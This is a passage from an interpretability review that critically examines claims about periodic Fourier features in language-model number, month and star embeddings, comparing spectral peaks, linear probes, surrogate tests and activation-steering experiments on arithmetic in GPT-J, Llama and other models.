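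The other new example is the night sky. Berdnikov and Liokumovich had found that language models place 188 stars and constellations on a sphere. If association depends only on the angle between two objects in the sky, the theory predicts spherical harmonics, the counterparts of sines and cosines on a sphere. The three that vary most slowly give the sphere, and faster ones should follow. Storan and colleagues found the harmonics in that order in five of seven models. In Mistral Large 2, the best-fitting sphere matched the true positions with an average cosine similarity of 0.92, compared with 0.12 when the objects were shuffled at random.

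The evidence that this sphere comes from text is less convincing. Embeddings from four stargazing guides matched the sky with a similarity of 0.55, against 0.22 for random exchanges. But Storan and colleagues chose those four from 24 astronomy books because their word associations correlated with the cosines of the true angles. The dot product of two points on a unit sphere is the cosine of the angle between them, so they had selected the books for almost the same property they later found. The books gave only weak evidence for the next set of harmonics (0.39 against 0.27), which the selection favours less directly. The explanation may well be right, since the guides contain only 131,000 words and simulations suggest that 32 to 64 times as much text would match the model. A fairer test would use guides chosen without looking at the angles.

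### A helix of proton numbers

In *From Neurons to Neutrons*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) give several reasons to think that their components are not phantoms. They trained networks to predict properties of atomic nuclei, such as the binding energy that holds them together, from the numbers of protons and neutrons. The embeddings of these numbers formed a helix. In a phantom pattern, each component would have a separate frequency, and slower waves would explain more variance.

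One piece of evidence is that the network predicted binding energy almost as well with only a few principal components. They argue that meaningless components would have caused a large loss of performance. I don't think that follows. The first principal component of a random walk preserves the order of all the positions by itself, and binding energy mostly rises with the number of protons, so a few phantom-like components could also predict it almost as well.

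The split between even and odd numbers, which appears in the third component of the proton embeddings, is much better evidence. Alternation is the fastest possible wave, so it should come last if the components reflect only smoothness. In a random walk through 118 positions, the fastest component would have about 0.01 percent of the variance. The split also has a physical basis, since protons tend to form pairs, and it was larger in networks that predicted unseen nuclei better.

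The helix appeared when the network learned binding energy but not when it learned other quantities. Kitouni and colleagues fitted an ideal helix to the embeddings and found that lengthening it shifted the predicted energies by a constant, while widening it increased their curvature. They fitted only the part that looked most like a helix, which makes the fit look better, but the changes in output show that the network uses these directions. These results do not make the helix a periodic computation. The even-odd split, for example, reflects a real alternation in nuclei, much as the circle of months reflects a regularity in text.

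### Telling the cases apart

A first check is to list the principal components with their frequencies and shares of variance. A random walk would give components with half a cycle, one cycle and one and a half cycles, holding about 61, 15 and 7 percent of the variance. A closed circle instead gives pairs of components with equal variance and whole numbers of cycles, and the months in a 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia roughly follow this pattern. Smoothness along the analyzed axis can't produce a set of frequencies that leaves out the slow waves, such as 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 in the transformer for addition modulo 113.

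The check depends on the order of the items. Bach's chords have their strongest wave at five cycles when listed by semitone, but at one cycle when listed by fifths. When slow waves have the most variance, similarity between neighbouring items would be enough to produce the pattern. That doesn't prove the pattern is an artifact of the analysis, because the months have such waves too.

In the Wikipedia sample, Storan and colleagues' predicted positions for the months matched the real ones with a cosine similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.35 after shuffling the names. This rules out a match by luck, but it doesn't rule out smoothness as the explanation, so a random walk would pass easily. The shuffling test on conversation turns has the same limitation. One reply to *the purposeful drunkard* suggests comparing the eigenvalues with those of permuted data, which has the same drawback if the permutation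 disrupts the time order.

A better comparison uses surrogate data, artificial series that are as smooth as the real ones but contain no rhythm. *Putative rhythms in attentional switching can be explained by aperiodic temporal structure* applies the idea to psychology experiments that look for rhythms in how accurately people respond. The usual recipe is to fit

$$x_t = \varphi x_{t-1} + \text{noise}$$

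to the real series, generate many artificial series from it, and ask whether the real spectrum has a peak that they rarely match. With a positive $\varphi$, this equation can produce slow drift but no spectral peak at an intermediate frequency. The drift alone can look impressive. For $\varphi = 0.9$, the expected power at a period of 100 steps is 14 times the average over all frequencies, so a test against shuffled data would find a slow "rhythm" that isn't there.

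Surrogate tests also miss some real rhythms. In simulations that added a sine wave to a random walk, the method recovered fast, strong oscillations best. It found few oscillations below 4 cycles per second, and few whose accuracy differed by less than 0.2 between peak and trough. Slow rhythms are the hardest to separate from drift because a short recording contains few of their cycles.

One can make a simple surrogate for a training run or a pass through the layers by reversing the direction of each update at random, keeping its length, and adding the updates up again. If the new path gives the same arch, the arch is not evidence about the order of events. One can also project a second training run onto the components of the first. If the two runs are independent random walks, the smooth cosine disappears, because the components were fitted to the random fluctuations of a single path.

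The surrogate must not match the real data's average similarity at every distance. If it did, it would reproduce any genuine oscillation along with the smoothness, and the comparison could not detect it.

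## Spectral peaks and decodable remainders in number embeddings

In most language models, the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999, taken in order, have spectral peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10. These peaks alone don't show that a model represents a number's last digit, which is its remainder after division by 10, because the same peaks appear in models where a linear probe on the embeddings can't predict the last digit better than chance.

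### Peaks in almost every model

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a single token for each number up to 520. The spectrum of its number embeddings had peaks at periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, and other pretrained models had similar peaks. The same architecture trained from scratch on addition alone had no such peaks.

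A pattern that depends only on a number's last digit repeats every ten numbers, so it can have power only at waves that complete a whole number of cycles every ten numbers. These waves, called the harmonics of period 10, have periods of 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2.

In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found the peaks much more widely, in transformers, recurrent models such as Mamba, and classical word vectors. The peaks appeared even without a model, when the researchers replaced each number's embedding with a count of how often the number occurs in the training text. All four researchers from the 2024 study also worked on this one.

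Round numbers are the likely reason. If every multiple of ten is more common than other numbers by the same amount, the excess is a list with a 1 at each multiple of ten and 0 elsewhere, which has equal power at all five periods. A probe that recognised round numbers perfectly but had to guess among the other nine digits would be right 20 percent of the time instead of 10.

The peaks are not quite universal. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (Kadlčík, Štefánik et al., 2025) found little sign of the wave pattern in OLMo 2 32B, although the model got only 0.05 percent of the study's addition problems wrong. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus et al., 2025) later reported that eight models had the same 63 strongest frequencies, but it left out models above 30 billion parameters for lack of hardware, and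 it used 63 because that was the largest number that gave perfect agreement. The models agreed less on random word pieces, but this is a weak comparison because word pieces have no natural order. If the peaks come from how often each number appears in text, models trained on similar text should agree anyway.

### What the harmonic power measures

Let $e(n)$ be the embedding of $n$, for $N$ numbers starting from 0, and let $T$ be a period that divides $N$. Call the numbers with remainder $r$ a class, with average embedding $\mu_r$, and let $\mu$ be the average over all numbers. Write $z = e^{-2\pi i\ell/T}$ for the turn that harmonic number $\ell$ makes from one number to the next. Since $z^T = 1$, the wave has the same value, $z^r$, for every member of a class, so we can add up each class first:

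$$F_{\ell/T} = \frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_{n} z^n e(n) = \frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_{r} z^r\,\frac{N}{T}\,\mu_r = \frac{\sqrt N}{T}\sum_{r} z^r \mu_r .$$

Only the class averages remain. The last sum is a Fourier transform of these $T$ averages, and a Fourier transform preserves total squared length up to a constant factor. Adding the power over all harmonics except frequency zero therefore gives

$$\Phi_T = \sum_{\ell=1}^{T-1}\lVert F_{\ell/T}\rVert^2 = N\cdot\frac{1}{T}\sum_{r=0}^{T-1}\lVert\mu_r-\mu\rVert^2 .$$

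The harmonic power is $N$ times the spread between the class averages. (Fu and colleagues prove this in an appendix, but a remark in their main text divides by $N$ where it should multiply.)

If $\Phi_T$ is zero, all the class averages coincide. The best-fitting logistic regression, the usual linear probe, then ignores the embedding and scores at chance, so harmonic power is necessary for this probe to work. Fu and colleagues state this for every linear probe, which is slightly too strong. For example, if the numbers 0 to 5 are embedded as the values −1, 1, −1, 1, 2, −2, the even and odd numbers both average zero, but the rule "negative means even" is right for four of the six.

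It is not sufficient, because the formula contains nothing about how widely the members of a class scatter around their average. Fu and colleagues prove this with an embedding that has a single coordinate,

$$e(n) = Ar + Bm, \qquad n = r + mT .$$

For $T=10$, $r$ is the last digit and $m$ is the number formed by the other digits, so 347 has $r=7$ and $m=34$. With $A=1$ and the numbers 0 to 999, the harmonic power is 8,250 whatever $B$ is, but almost everything else changes:

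| $B$ | Embedding of 347 | Power at period 10, relative to nearby frequencies | Best linear accuracy for the last digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.34 | 1,000,000 times | 100% |
| 1 | 41 | 100 times | 10.9% |
| 10 | 347 | about equal | 10.9% |

In the first row, all numbers ending in 7 have values between 7 and 7.99, and those ending in 8 start at 8. In the second row, 347, 338, 329 and 410 all have the value 41. Ten numbers share this value, one for each last digit, so no probe can do better than guess the last digit. The peak at period 10 is still a hundred times as high as its surroundings.

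The third row, the ordinary number line, has the same harmonic power but no peak, just as the list 0 to 7 had some power at its fastest frequency without containing an oscillation. Only the power persists for any $B$, although Fu and colleagues say the peak does. The power at period 10 is about $(AT/B)^2$ times that at nearby frequencies, so for $B$ above 10 the peak becomes a dip. The second row shows that their conclusion holds for visible peaks too.

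The total power at the non-harmonic frequencies, divided by $N$, equals the total scatter within classes, but it doesn't give the direction of that scatter. Putting the two parts of the second embedding in separate coordinates turns 347 into (7, 34) instead of 41. The power spectrum, summed over coordinates, stays the same at every frequency above zero, because the last digit has power only at the harmonics and $m$ only at the other frequencies. Yet a linear probe can now read the last digit from the first coordinate with 100 percent accuracy, compared with 10.9 percent before the split.

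A more useful quantity than power is the ratio of spread between classes to spread within them, along the direction $v$ where that ratio is largest:

$$\lambda = \max_v \frac{v^\top S_B\, v}{v^\top S_W\, v},$$

where $S_B$ is the covariance matrix of the class averages and $S_W$ is that of the scatter around them. For the embedding that sends 347 to 41, $\lambda$ is 8.25/833, or about 0.01. Fu and colleagues prove that

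$$\frac{\Phi_T}{N(T-1)\,\lambda_{\max}(S_W)} \;\le\; \lambda \;\le\; \frac{\Phi_T}{N\,\lambda_{\min}(S_W)},$$

where $\lambda_{\max}(S_W)$ and $\lambda_{\min}(S_W)$ are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of $S_W$. If the scatter is much larger in some directions than in others, these bounds are far apart and the power says little about separation.

### Four architectures, one training text

To see whether this happens in practice, Fu and colleagues trained several models on the same ten billion tokens of educational web pages. The tokenizer gave each number from 0 to 999 its own token. They then fitted logistic regressions to predict remainders from the embeddings and tested them on numbers held out of the fitting. The held-out test is essential here, since a probe with 1,024 coordinates can fit almost any labelling of 900 numbers. Their score corrects for guessing:

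$$\kappa = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/T}{1 - 1/T},$$

which they multiply by 100, so that 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

The table gives the scores for the last digit. Muon and AdamW are optimizers, which are rules for turning gradients into weight updates. Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 are linear recurrent models, and the LSTM is an older, nonlinear recurrent model.

| Model | Score with Muon | Score with AdamW |
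|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4 | 72.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8 | 69.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| LSTM | not trained | near 0 |

All these models had clear peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10, and the optimizer barely affected the spectra. The LSTM had more harmonic power at period 10 than the transformer, but its $\lambda$ was about a hundred times smaller. Its scatter within classes was uneven, with the largest eigenvalue of $S_W$ 8,569 times the smallest.

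The LSTM had 232 million parameters, while the other models had 316 to 320 million. Its scores should be compared with the AdamW column rather than with the transformer's 85, but the gap is still far too large for the optimizer to explain. Reducing the LSTM from 12 layers to four didn't help. Adding residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, raised the score to 39 for the last digit and 85 for odd versus even, so recurrence itself was not the obstacle.

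Fu and colleagues note that the original LSTM's spectrum closely resembles that of the raw number frequencies, and suggest that its embeddings contain little about numbers beyond those frequencies. An LSTM that had learned less about language in general would give the same result. Comparing the models at equal loss would help separate these explanations.

The transformer trained with Muon scored 96.1 for remainders modulo 2, 63.5 modulo 5 and 34.9 modulo 4, and was near chance for 3, 7 and 9. The score for 5 is lower than the one for 10, although the last digit determines the remainder modulo 5. The probe for 10 got the last digit right 87 percent of the time, so reducing its predictions modulo 5 would give a score of at least 84. The direct linear probe for 5 probably does worse because it has to treat numbers ending in 2 and 7 as one class even if their embeddings lie far apart. A low score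 from a linear probe is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing. The score for 4 is about what parity alone would give, since knowing only whether a number is odd or even is enough to guess its remainder modulo 4 correctly half the time, for a score of 33.

In eight pretrained models, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion, the probe scores modulo 2, 5 and 10 were all above 98. These scores establish that the models' embeddings represent the last digit, which the spectral peak does not establish. Only DeepSeek-V3 did well modulo 7, with a score of 84.

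Kadlčík and colleagues used a probe that assumes sinusoidal structure to recover the exact number from its embedding, not just the remainder. In most of the models they tested, the probe was right almost every time on numbers left out of its training. It scored zero on random vectors and on shuffled embeddings, so the probe's own flexibility can't explain the result.

Last digits are also decodable deeper in the network. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024), probes that place hidden states on a circle for each digit reached perfect validation accuracy at the best layer of Mistral 7B. In Llama 3 8B, probes trained on numerals identified up to 68.6 percent of the number words from "zero" to "fifty", even though a word such as "twenty-two" shares no tokens with 22.

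Fu and colleagues tested longer numbers by training probes to read the remainders of numbers up to 999,999 from the hidden state at the last token. The probes scored at least 98 modulo 10, but this test is less demanding than it looks because the last token contains the last digit, which determines the remainder. Modulo 7, where the remainder depends on all the digits, the probes stayed at chance.

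### What the training text contributes

Fu and colleagues next trained the transformer on altered versions of the text. In the most drastic version, they replaced every number with one drawn at random, keeping only how common each number is overall. The peaks were almost unchanged, but the last digit was no longer decodable. Number frequencies alone are enough to produce the peaks, plausibly because these models use the same vectors to read tokens and to score the next one, so common numbers need vectors that get higher scores.

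The other alterations left some connection between numbers and their surroundings.

| Training text | Score for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Original | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers visible to one another | 77.2 |
| Context of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| At most two numbers visible to one another | 53.0 |
| Context of 8 tokens | 51.7 |
| Context of 4 tokens | 47.4 |
| Numbers never visible to one another | 45.0 |
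| Context of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped for a run of numbers from other documents | 28.8 |
| Numbers drawn at random | chance |

Nearby words and nearby numbers both help the model learn last digits. When the model could use only words as context, it still learned a good deal about last digits. The score fell further when the numbers were replaced with numbers from other documents, which kept a realistic order but no longer matched the words. The results with short contexts are harder to interpret because shortening the context removes both words and numbers.

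Classical methods trained on the same text scored lower than the transformer that was never shown two numbers together. Word2vec scored 29.3, and a method based directly on co-occurrence counts scored 27.1. As with the months, co-occurrence in text can produce an arrangement that looks mathematical, but here the learning method affects how usable that arrangement is.

Decodable digits may help with later learning. When both models were fine-tuned on six-digit and nine-digit addition, the one trained on the original text learned much faster than the one trained on random numbers. But the second model had missed everything that text can teach about numbers, including their approximate size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the last digit.

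### Addition with one token or several

Models can also acquire decodable remainders from arithmetic, depending on how the tokenizer splits the numbers. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on addition problems, using three-digit tokens. For numbers of up to nine digits, each token of the answer satisfies

$$c_i = (a_i + b_i + \gamma_i) \bmod 1000,$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the corresponding tokens of the two numbers and $\gamma_i$ is the carry, 0 or 1. The model thus has to do modular addition even though the task is ordinary addition. With both optimizers, the embeddings developed sharp peaks and the probes for 2, 5 and 10 were nearly perfect.

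The result was different when both numbers and their sum fitted into single tokens. There are only about 500,000 such problems, and none of their sums wraps around. Fu and colleagues point out that the same equations hold modulo 1000 and modulo 1111, so nothing in the task favours a circle of 1,000 numbers. Models trained with Muon developed peaks at unrelated frequencies, and probe accuracy stayed near chance. With AdamW, one run generalised after a delay and the other never did. This fits Zhou and colleagues' earlier finding that GPT-2-XL had no peaks when trained from scratch on addition, since their problems also used single tokens.

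Another comparison used the same six-digit addition problems with different tokenizers. Three-digit tokens gave spectral peaks and decodable remainders, while six-digit tokens gave neither. This is good evidence that splitting numbers into tokens creates the modular problem.

The choice of number base affects which remainders the model learns. Training on numbers written in base 15 made remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15 decodable, but with base 16 the probes performed at chance. Fu and colleagues attribute the difference to the Chinese remainder theorem, because addition modulo 15 splits into independent additions modulo 3 and 5, while addition modulo 16 doesn't split this way. This can't be the whole explanation, since networks learn circular representations for addition modulo 113, which doesn't split either. The last digit of a base-16 number also shows whether the number is odd, and it is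 unclear why the model didn't learn even that.

### Did earlier studies infer too much from spectra?

Fu et al. say that Nanda et al. and Zhou et al. concluded from Fourier spectra that models had learned modular structure, and call this inference unreliable. They are right about the inference, but neither study relied on spectra alone.

It hardly applies to Nanda and colleagues, who claim that their network adds angles, not that a probe can sort its embeddings into classes. They call the periodicity in the network "suggestive evidence", then trace the computation through the weights and delete frequencies, with the large effects described earlier. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) has since repeated such deletions on addition modulo 31, with randomly chosen frequencies as a control. Fu and colleagues' theorem also concerns remainders modulo a divisor of $N$, and Nanda and colleagues' modulus,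 113, is prime.

Zhou and colleagues also intervened on a GPT-2-XL fine-tuned to add, removing frequencies from what its attention layers and perceptrons contribute to the scores of the possible answers. "High" frequencies here have periods of about ten numbers or less.

| Frequencies removed | From | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 99.7% |
| High | Attention and perceptrons | 27.1% |
| High | Attention only | 78.4% |
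| High | Perceptrons only | 98.1% |
| Low | Attention and perceptrons | 5.9% |
| Low | Attention only | 99.1% |
| Low | Perceptrons only | 35.9% |

The model's answers clearly depend on both frequency ranges. The drop to 27.1 percent is weaker evidence for digit arithmetic than it seems, because a list of scores that is high only at the right answer has equal power at all frequencies. Removing the high frequencies would blur that peak into its neighbours whatever algorithm had produced it. The errors after removing low frequencies from the perceptrons are more specific, since the model was typically wrong by 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. A single narrow spike at the right answer would have remained the highest score, so the remaining scores must have been higher for numbers with the right last digit.

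These interventions act on later layers, not on the embeddings. Zhou and colleagues tested the effect of pretrained embeddings on addition. GPT-2-small reached 54 percent accuracy when trained entirely from scratch, but 100 percent in all five runs when they gave it pretrained embeddings, kept those fixed and trained the rest from scratch. They credit the Fourier features, but the pretrained embeddings also contain other information, including the size of the numbers, so the criticism is fair here. Repeating the experiment with the harmonics of period 10 removed, and again with an equal amount of other spectral power removed, would show how much of the improvement comes from the periodic part.

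## Testing whether a language model computes with its periodic features

To test whether language models use the periodic features that probes detect, several groups have edited a model's activations while it did arithmetic. Their results support claims of four different strengths.

| Claim about a feature | Test | How the test can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | A probe recovers the feature from activations | The model may never use it |
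| Steerable | Changing the feature changes the answer as predicted | The edit may have to be unnaturally large |
| Necessary | The model fails at the task without the feature | Any large deletion can disrupt a model |
| Dominant | Editing the feature alone has most of the effect of editing the whole activation | The share can depend on the layer and the scoring |

Suppose that swapping a whole activation raises the score of a new answer by 10, and swapping only its Fourier features raises it by 2. The features are steerable, but they account for only 20 percent of the effect. They could still be necessary, just as the tens digit of 47 is necessary but not sufficient to identify the number.

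### A helix for every number

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They fitted the residual stream at the first number's token with a straight line and four circles:

$$h_a \approx C\,B(a)^\top, \qquad B(a) = \Big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\ \text{ for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100\Big].$$

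Here $a$ is the number and $C$ is a matrix of regression coefficients. The linear term stretches each circle into a helix, so the shape is called a generalised helix.

They chose periods 2, 5 and 10 from spectral peaks in GPT-J, and 100 partly because people write numbers in base 10. The peak at period 2 appeared when they transformed 360 numbers but not 361. Spectral leakage probably explains much of this difference. With 361 numbers, period 2 falls halfway between two frequency bins, which cuts its peak to about 41 percent of its power. Periods 5 and 10 stay close to a bin, so their peaks lose little power.

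In the main test, the researchers replaced a number's vector while the model was running. For example, when the model read 17 + 25, they might replace the vector at 17 with the helix formula's vector for 32, then measure how much the model's score for 57 (32 + 25) rose. For comparison, they also tried the real vector for 32, its first nine principal components, and a ninth-degree polynomial fit. The table gives the rise in GPT-J at the best layer, averaged over 100 pairs of prompts.

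| Task | Real vector | Nine principal components | Helix | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 3.09 |
| $a - 23$ | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
| $a$ divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| $1.5 \times a$ | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.84 |
| $a$ modulo 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.88 |
| Solve $x - a = 0$ | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix had 86 percent of the real vector's effect. Circles without the straight line scored 6.83, so the circles account for most of the helix's effect. The helix also did well on numbers that Kantamneni and Tegmark had left out of the fit.

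Nine adjustable functions can fit many shapes, so the researchers repeated the fit with the numbers in random order. The shuffled helix had no useful effect, which rules out flexibility alone as the explanation, but any smooth curve might have passed this test. The polynomial is a better control because it is smooth and has as many terms as the helix. It had only 37 percent of the real vector's effect on addition, which is good evidence that the periods themselves matter.

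The periodic features matter less on other tasks. For division by 5 and multiplication by 1.5, the polynomial did about as well as the helix, and the principal components did better than both. The principal components also beat the helix slightly on $x - a = 0$, where the model only has to copy a number. The vectors evidently contain information about numbers that the helix doesn't capture, and some tasks depend on it.

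Deleting the helix's directions from the residual stream damaged addition about as much as deleting the whole vector. Kantamneni and Tegmark take this as evidence that the helix is necessary, but they didn't compare it with deleting other directions of similar variance, so the size of the deletion could account for part of the damage. The substitution results are stronger evidence. At the number's own token in GPT-J, the helix can be read and steered, and it plays the dominant role in addition.

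### From two helices to their sum

The addition happens at the last token of the prompt, the equals sign. In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for $a$ and $b$ to that token. The multilayer perceptrons in layers 14 to 18 produce a helix for $a+b$, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into scores for the possible answers. At some layers, inserting a nine-parameter helix for $a+b$ restored the answer better than inserting 27 principal components.

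GPT-J could solve 80 percent of the prompts using about 1 percent of its neurons, with the other neurons fixed at their average activity. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the input to each of these neurons with straight lines and waves in $a$, $b$ and $a+b$. With the fitted values, the model achieved roughly 75 percent of its performance with the real values.

They call the algorithm the Clock, but they could not isolate the step that multiplies the coordinates. The Pizza algorithm also starts with circles for the inputs and ends with waves in the sum, so their evidence doesn't establish whether GPT-J uses the Clock or the Pizza. It shows where the sum appears and which parts of the model produce it. In Llama, the helix for the sum had a weaker effect than in the other two models, and they think Llama probably uses a modified algorithm.

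GPT-J's mistakes fit the periodic account well. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7 percent were too small by exactly 10 and 27.9 percent were too large by 10. A wave with a period of 10 has the same value at 47 and 57, so a model that reads the short-period waves correctly and the long-period ones badly would make this error. The errors of −10 were not significantly more common when the last digits required a carry, which is evidence against the alternative explanation that the model fails to carry.

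A model might use circles instead of a seemingly simpler number line because fast waves separate neighbouring numbers much better, as in Haiku's character counts. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's number representations with an $R^2$ of 0.997 and added numbers by adding their positions along it. This gave the right answer less than 20 percent of the time for sums below 100, while GPT-J itself was right over 80 percent of the time. For numbers from 0 to 99, an $R^2$ of 0.997 still leaves a typical error of about 1.6, which is larger than the gap between neighbours.

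### Heuristics or an algorithm

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue for a different view in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. As Kantamneni and Tegmark summarise it, specific neurons implement heuristics, and the model has no definite algorithm for arithmetic.

Heuristics could together add 27 and 35 without any one neuron computing the sum. One neuron might respond to two odd inputs by raising the scores of all even answers. Another might raise the scores of answers that end in 2, and a third the scores of answers between 55 and 70. The combined scores would then be highest at 62.

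Much of this is compatible with the helix. Raising the scores of all even answers adds a wave with a period of 2. Raising the scores of answers that end in 2 adds harmonics of period 10, and a slow wave can favour a broad range of answers. It may be correct to describe the same neuron as both a heuristic and a wave.

The two views differ on how the neurons work together. If the model adds angles, a neuron with a period of 10 that responds to 3 + 4 should respond about equally to 13 + 24. The phases of its input and output waves should also be related, as they are in Gromov's networks for modular addition. If the model uses a collection of heuristics, the phases need not be related, and some rules could work only for numbers below 20. In GPT-J, the fitted waves account for about three quarters of the performance of the important neurons, which favours a common rule, but the remaining quarter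 could reflect exceptions. The case for a common rule is weaker in Llama, where Nikankin and colleagues found important neurons with patterns unlike those in GPT-J.

### Six months after August

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model's vectors for the months lie on a circle, an arrangement that word statistics alone can produce. The model could in principle answer by moving six places around that circle.

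Llama's accuracy at adding an offset to a month suggests that it doesn't compute with its periodic features. If it counted around a circle, going past December would be no harder than going past June. But it was always right when the month's number plus the offset came to at most 12, and right only 55 percent of the time when the total was larger.

To locate the computation, Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search. This method trains a small set of perpendicular directions, the columns of a matrix $R$, while leaving the model unchanged. It then replaces one prompt's coordinates along those directions with another's:

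$$h' = h_{\text{old}} + R\,(R^\top h_{\text{new}} - R^\top h_{\text{old}}).$$

The training rewards directions for which this swap changes the answer in the way a stated hypothesis predicts. For example, if the directions carry the starting month, a swap from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should make the model answer "December".

Just before the perceptron in layer 18, eight directions at the last token were enough to swap the starting month with 93 percent success, and another eight swapped the offset with 98 percent success. Just after the perceptron, success for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, while eight directions could swap the answer with 85 percent success. This perceptron therefore does a large part of combining the starting month and offset into the answer.

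The probes found a circle of months at the month's own token throughout the layers, but no reliable circle at the last token until layers 22 to 25. Feucht and colleagues searched only the first five principal components, so they could have missed a weaker circle at layer 18. Their next experiments don't depend on that search.

Researchers took the answer coordinates from "6 + 8 =" and put them into an unrelated question about months. The model answered February, the month that corresponds to 14. Such swaps worked about as often as the model correctly answers unedited month questions. Coordinates from "six months after August" also made an addition prompt produce 14. Month questions with totals of 3 and 15 both have the answer March, but their coordinates made addition prompts produce different numbers. On a 12-month circle, 3 and 15 would be the same point.

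The swaps from months into addition produced the expected total in over 60 percent of cases, counting answers exactly 100 too large. They often did so even for questions the model had answered wrongly. For questions such as "twenty months after October", 63 percent of swaps produced the correct total. It seems that Llama often adds correctly but then fails to convert a total such as 30 into June.

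The extra hundreds make sense if the model represents the total with periodic waves. At layer 18, probes trained on ordinary addition detected waves with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. All six periods divide 100, so each wave has the same value at 14 and 114.

The weekday results are less consistent. The swaps worked best with Monday counted as 5, but steering worked best with Saturday counted as 0, and Feucht and colleagues say they have no good explanation for counting Saturday as 0. The two numberings may be the same. If Monday is 5, then Saturday is 10, and the waves used to steer weekdays had periods of 2, 5 and 10, so they have the same values at 0 and 10. Adding 10 to the steering targets 0 to 6 gives 10 to 16, which all match the right days when Monday is 5.

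### Twenty-eight neurons

Feucht and colleagues then looked for neurons in layer 18 whose output lies largely along the directions that carry the answer to an addition. Using a threshold chosen by eye, they found 28, about 0.2 percent of the neurons in that layer's perceptron. All but one of the neurons that met the same threshold for months, weekdays or hours were among these 28, and the researchers ignored the exception.

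The table shows accuracy with either the 28 neurons or all the other neurons in the perceptron set to zero. For the questions about time, offsets stay within one cycle.

| Task | Intact | Only the 28 kept | The 28 removed | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 14.3% |
| Months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 8.3% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 4.2% |
| Addition | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 0.5% |

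These neurons are necessary for normal performance. As the second column shows, removing more than 99 percent of the perceptron did much less harm than removing these few neurons, so the size of the deletion can't explain the damage. The neurons are also dominant within their perceptron. They are only part of the mechanism, since accuracy without them remained well above chance and every other layer was intact throughout.

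The neurons form clusters by period. Each neuron's activity oscillates with one of the six periods as the total increases, and its output points into the plane for that period. For "four hours after 18:00", the outputs in each of the four clusters with the shortest periods summed to a vector pointing roughly at the position of 22.

Llama's perceptrons are gated, so each neuron multiplies two numbers computed from the residual stream. In 17 of the 28 neurons, one of these numbers depended mainly on the starting time and the other mainly on the offset. These neurons could perform the multiplication that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find in GPT-J, whose perceptrons have no gates. However, as in Gromov's networks, the neurons would still have to cancel the wave in the difference between the inputs. On ordinary addition, both numbers in every neuron depended on both inputs, so the model does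 not always separate the inputs this way.

Two of the neurons track whether the total is odd or even. One fires only when both inputs are even, which looks like a heuristic, but its output lies in the plane for period 2. Removing just these two neurons moved probability from the right answer to its neighbours. Neurons like these make it hard to tell, by examining neurons individually, whether the model computes with heuristics or periodic features.

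### Steering at ten times the normal strength

The 28 neurons write waves, but that doesn't show how much later layers rely on the planes that the probes found. Feucht and colleagues tested this by steering. At layer 18, they measured how far a prompt's activation lay from the centre of each plane, called that distance $r_T$, and moved the activation to the angle for a new total $n'$:

$$\big(\alpha\, r_T \cos\tfrac{2\pi n'}{T},\ \ \alpha\, r_T \sin\tfrac{2\pi n'}{T}\big).$$

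With $\alpha = 1$, the activation would keep its normal distance from the centre, but the reported results use $\alpha = 10$. At that strength, steering towards 6 made June the most likely answer on average, even though the probes' training data contained no questions about months. Results on individual prompts were much less consistent. Steering succeeded for most targets with "seven months after January" but largely failed with "three months after January".

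The need for a tenfold edit suggests that much of the information about the total lies outside the probed planes. Suppose later layers read the total from ten equally strong sources and the edit changes only one. The other nine still carry the old total, so the new total outweighs it only when the edited source is more than nine times as strong as before. The real model is more complicated, but Feucht and colleagues also say that these features alone may not fully override the later computation. For months, then, editing the planes can steer the model's output, but nobody has shown that the planes are its main source of information about the total.

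### Llama and Gemma compared

In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) estimated the share directly. They used distributed alignment search to find directions that control the answer to an arithmetic problem, then ranked those directions by how closely they align with the Fourier planes. They then swapped only some of the ranked directions to measure how much of the full swap's effect those directions account for.

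| | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Directions in the full swap | 16 | 22 |
| Effect of the 11 most Fourier-aligned | 84% | 23% |
| Effect of the others alone | little | 7% |
| Average squared cosine between the 11 and the Fourier planes | 13.1% | 2.6% |
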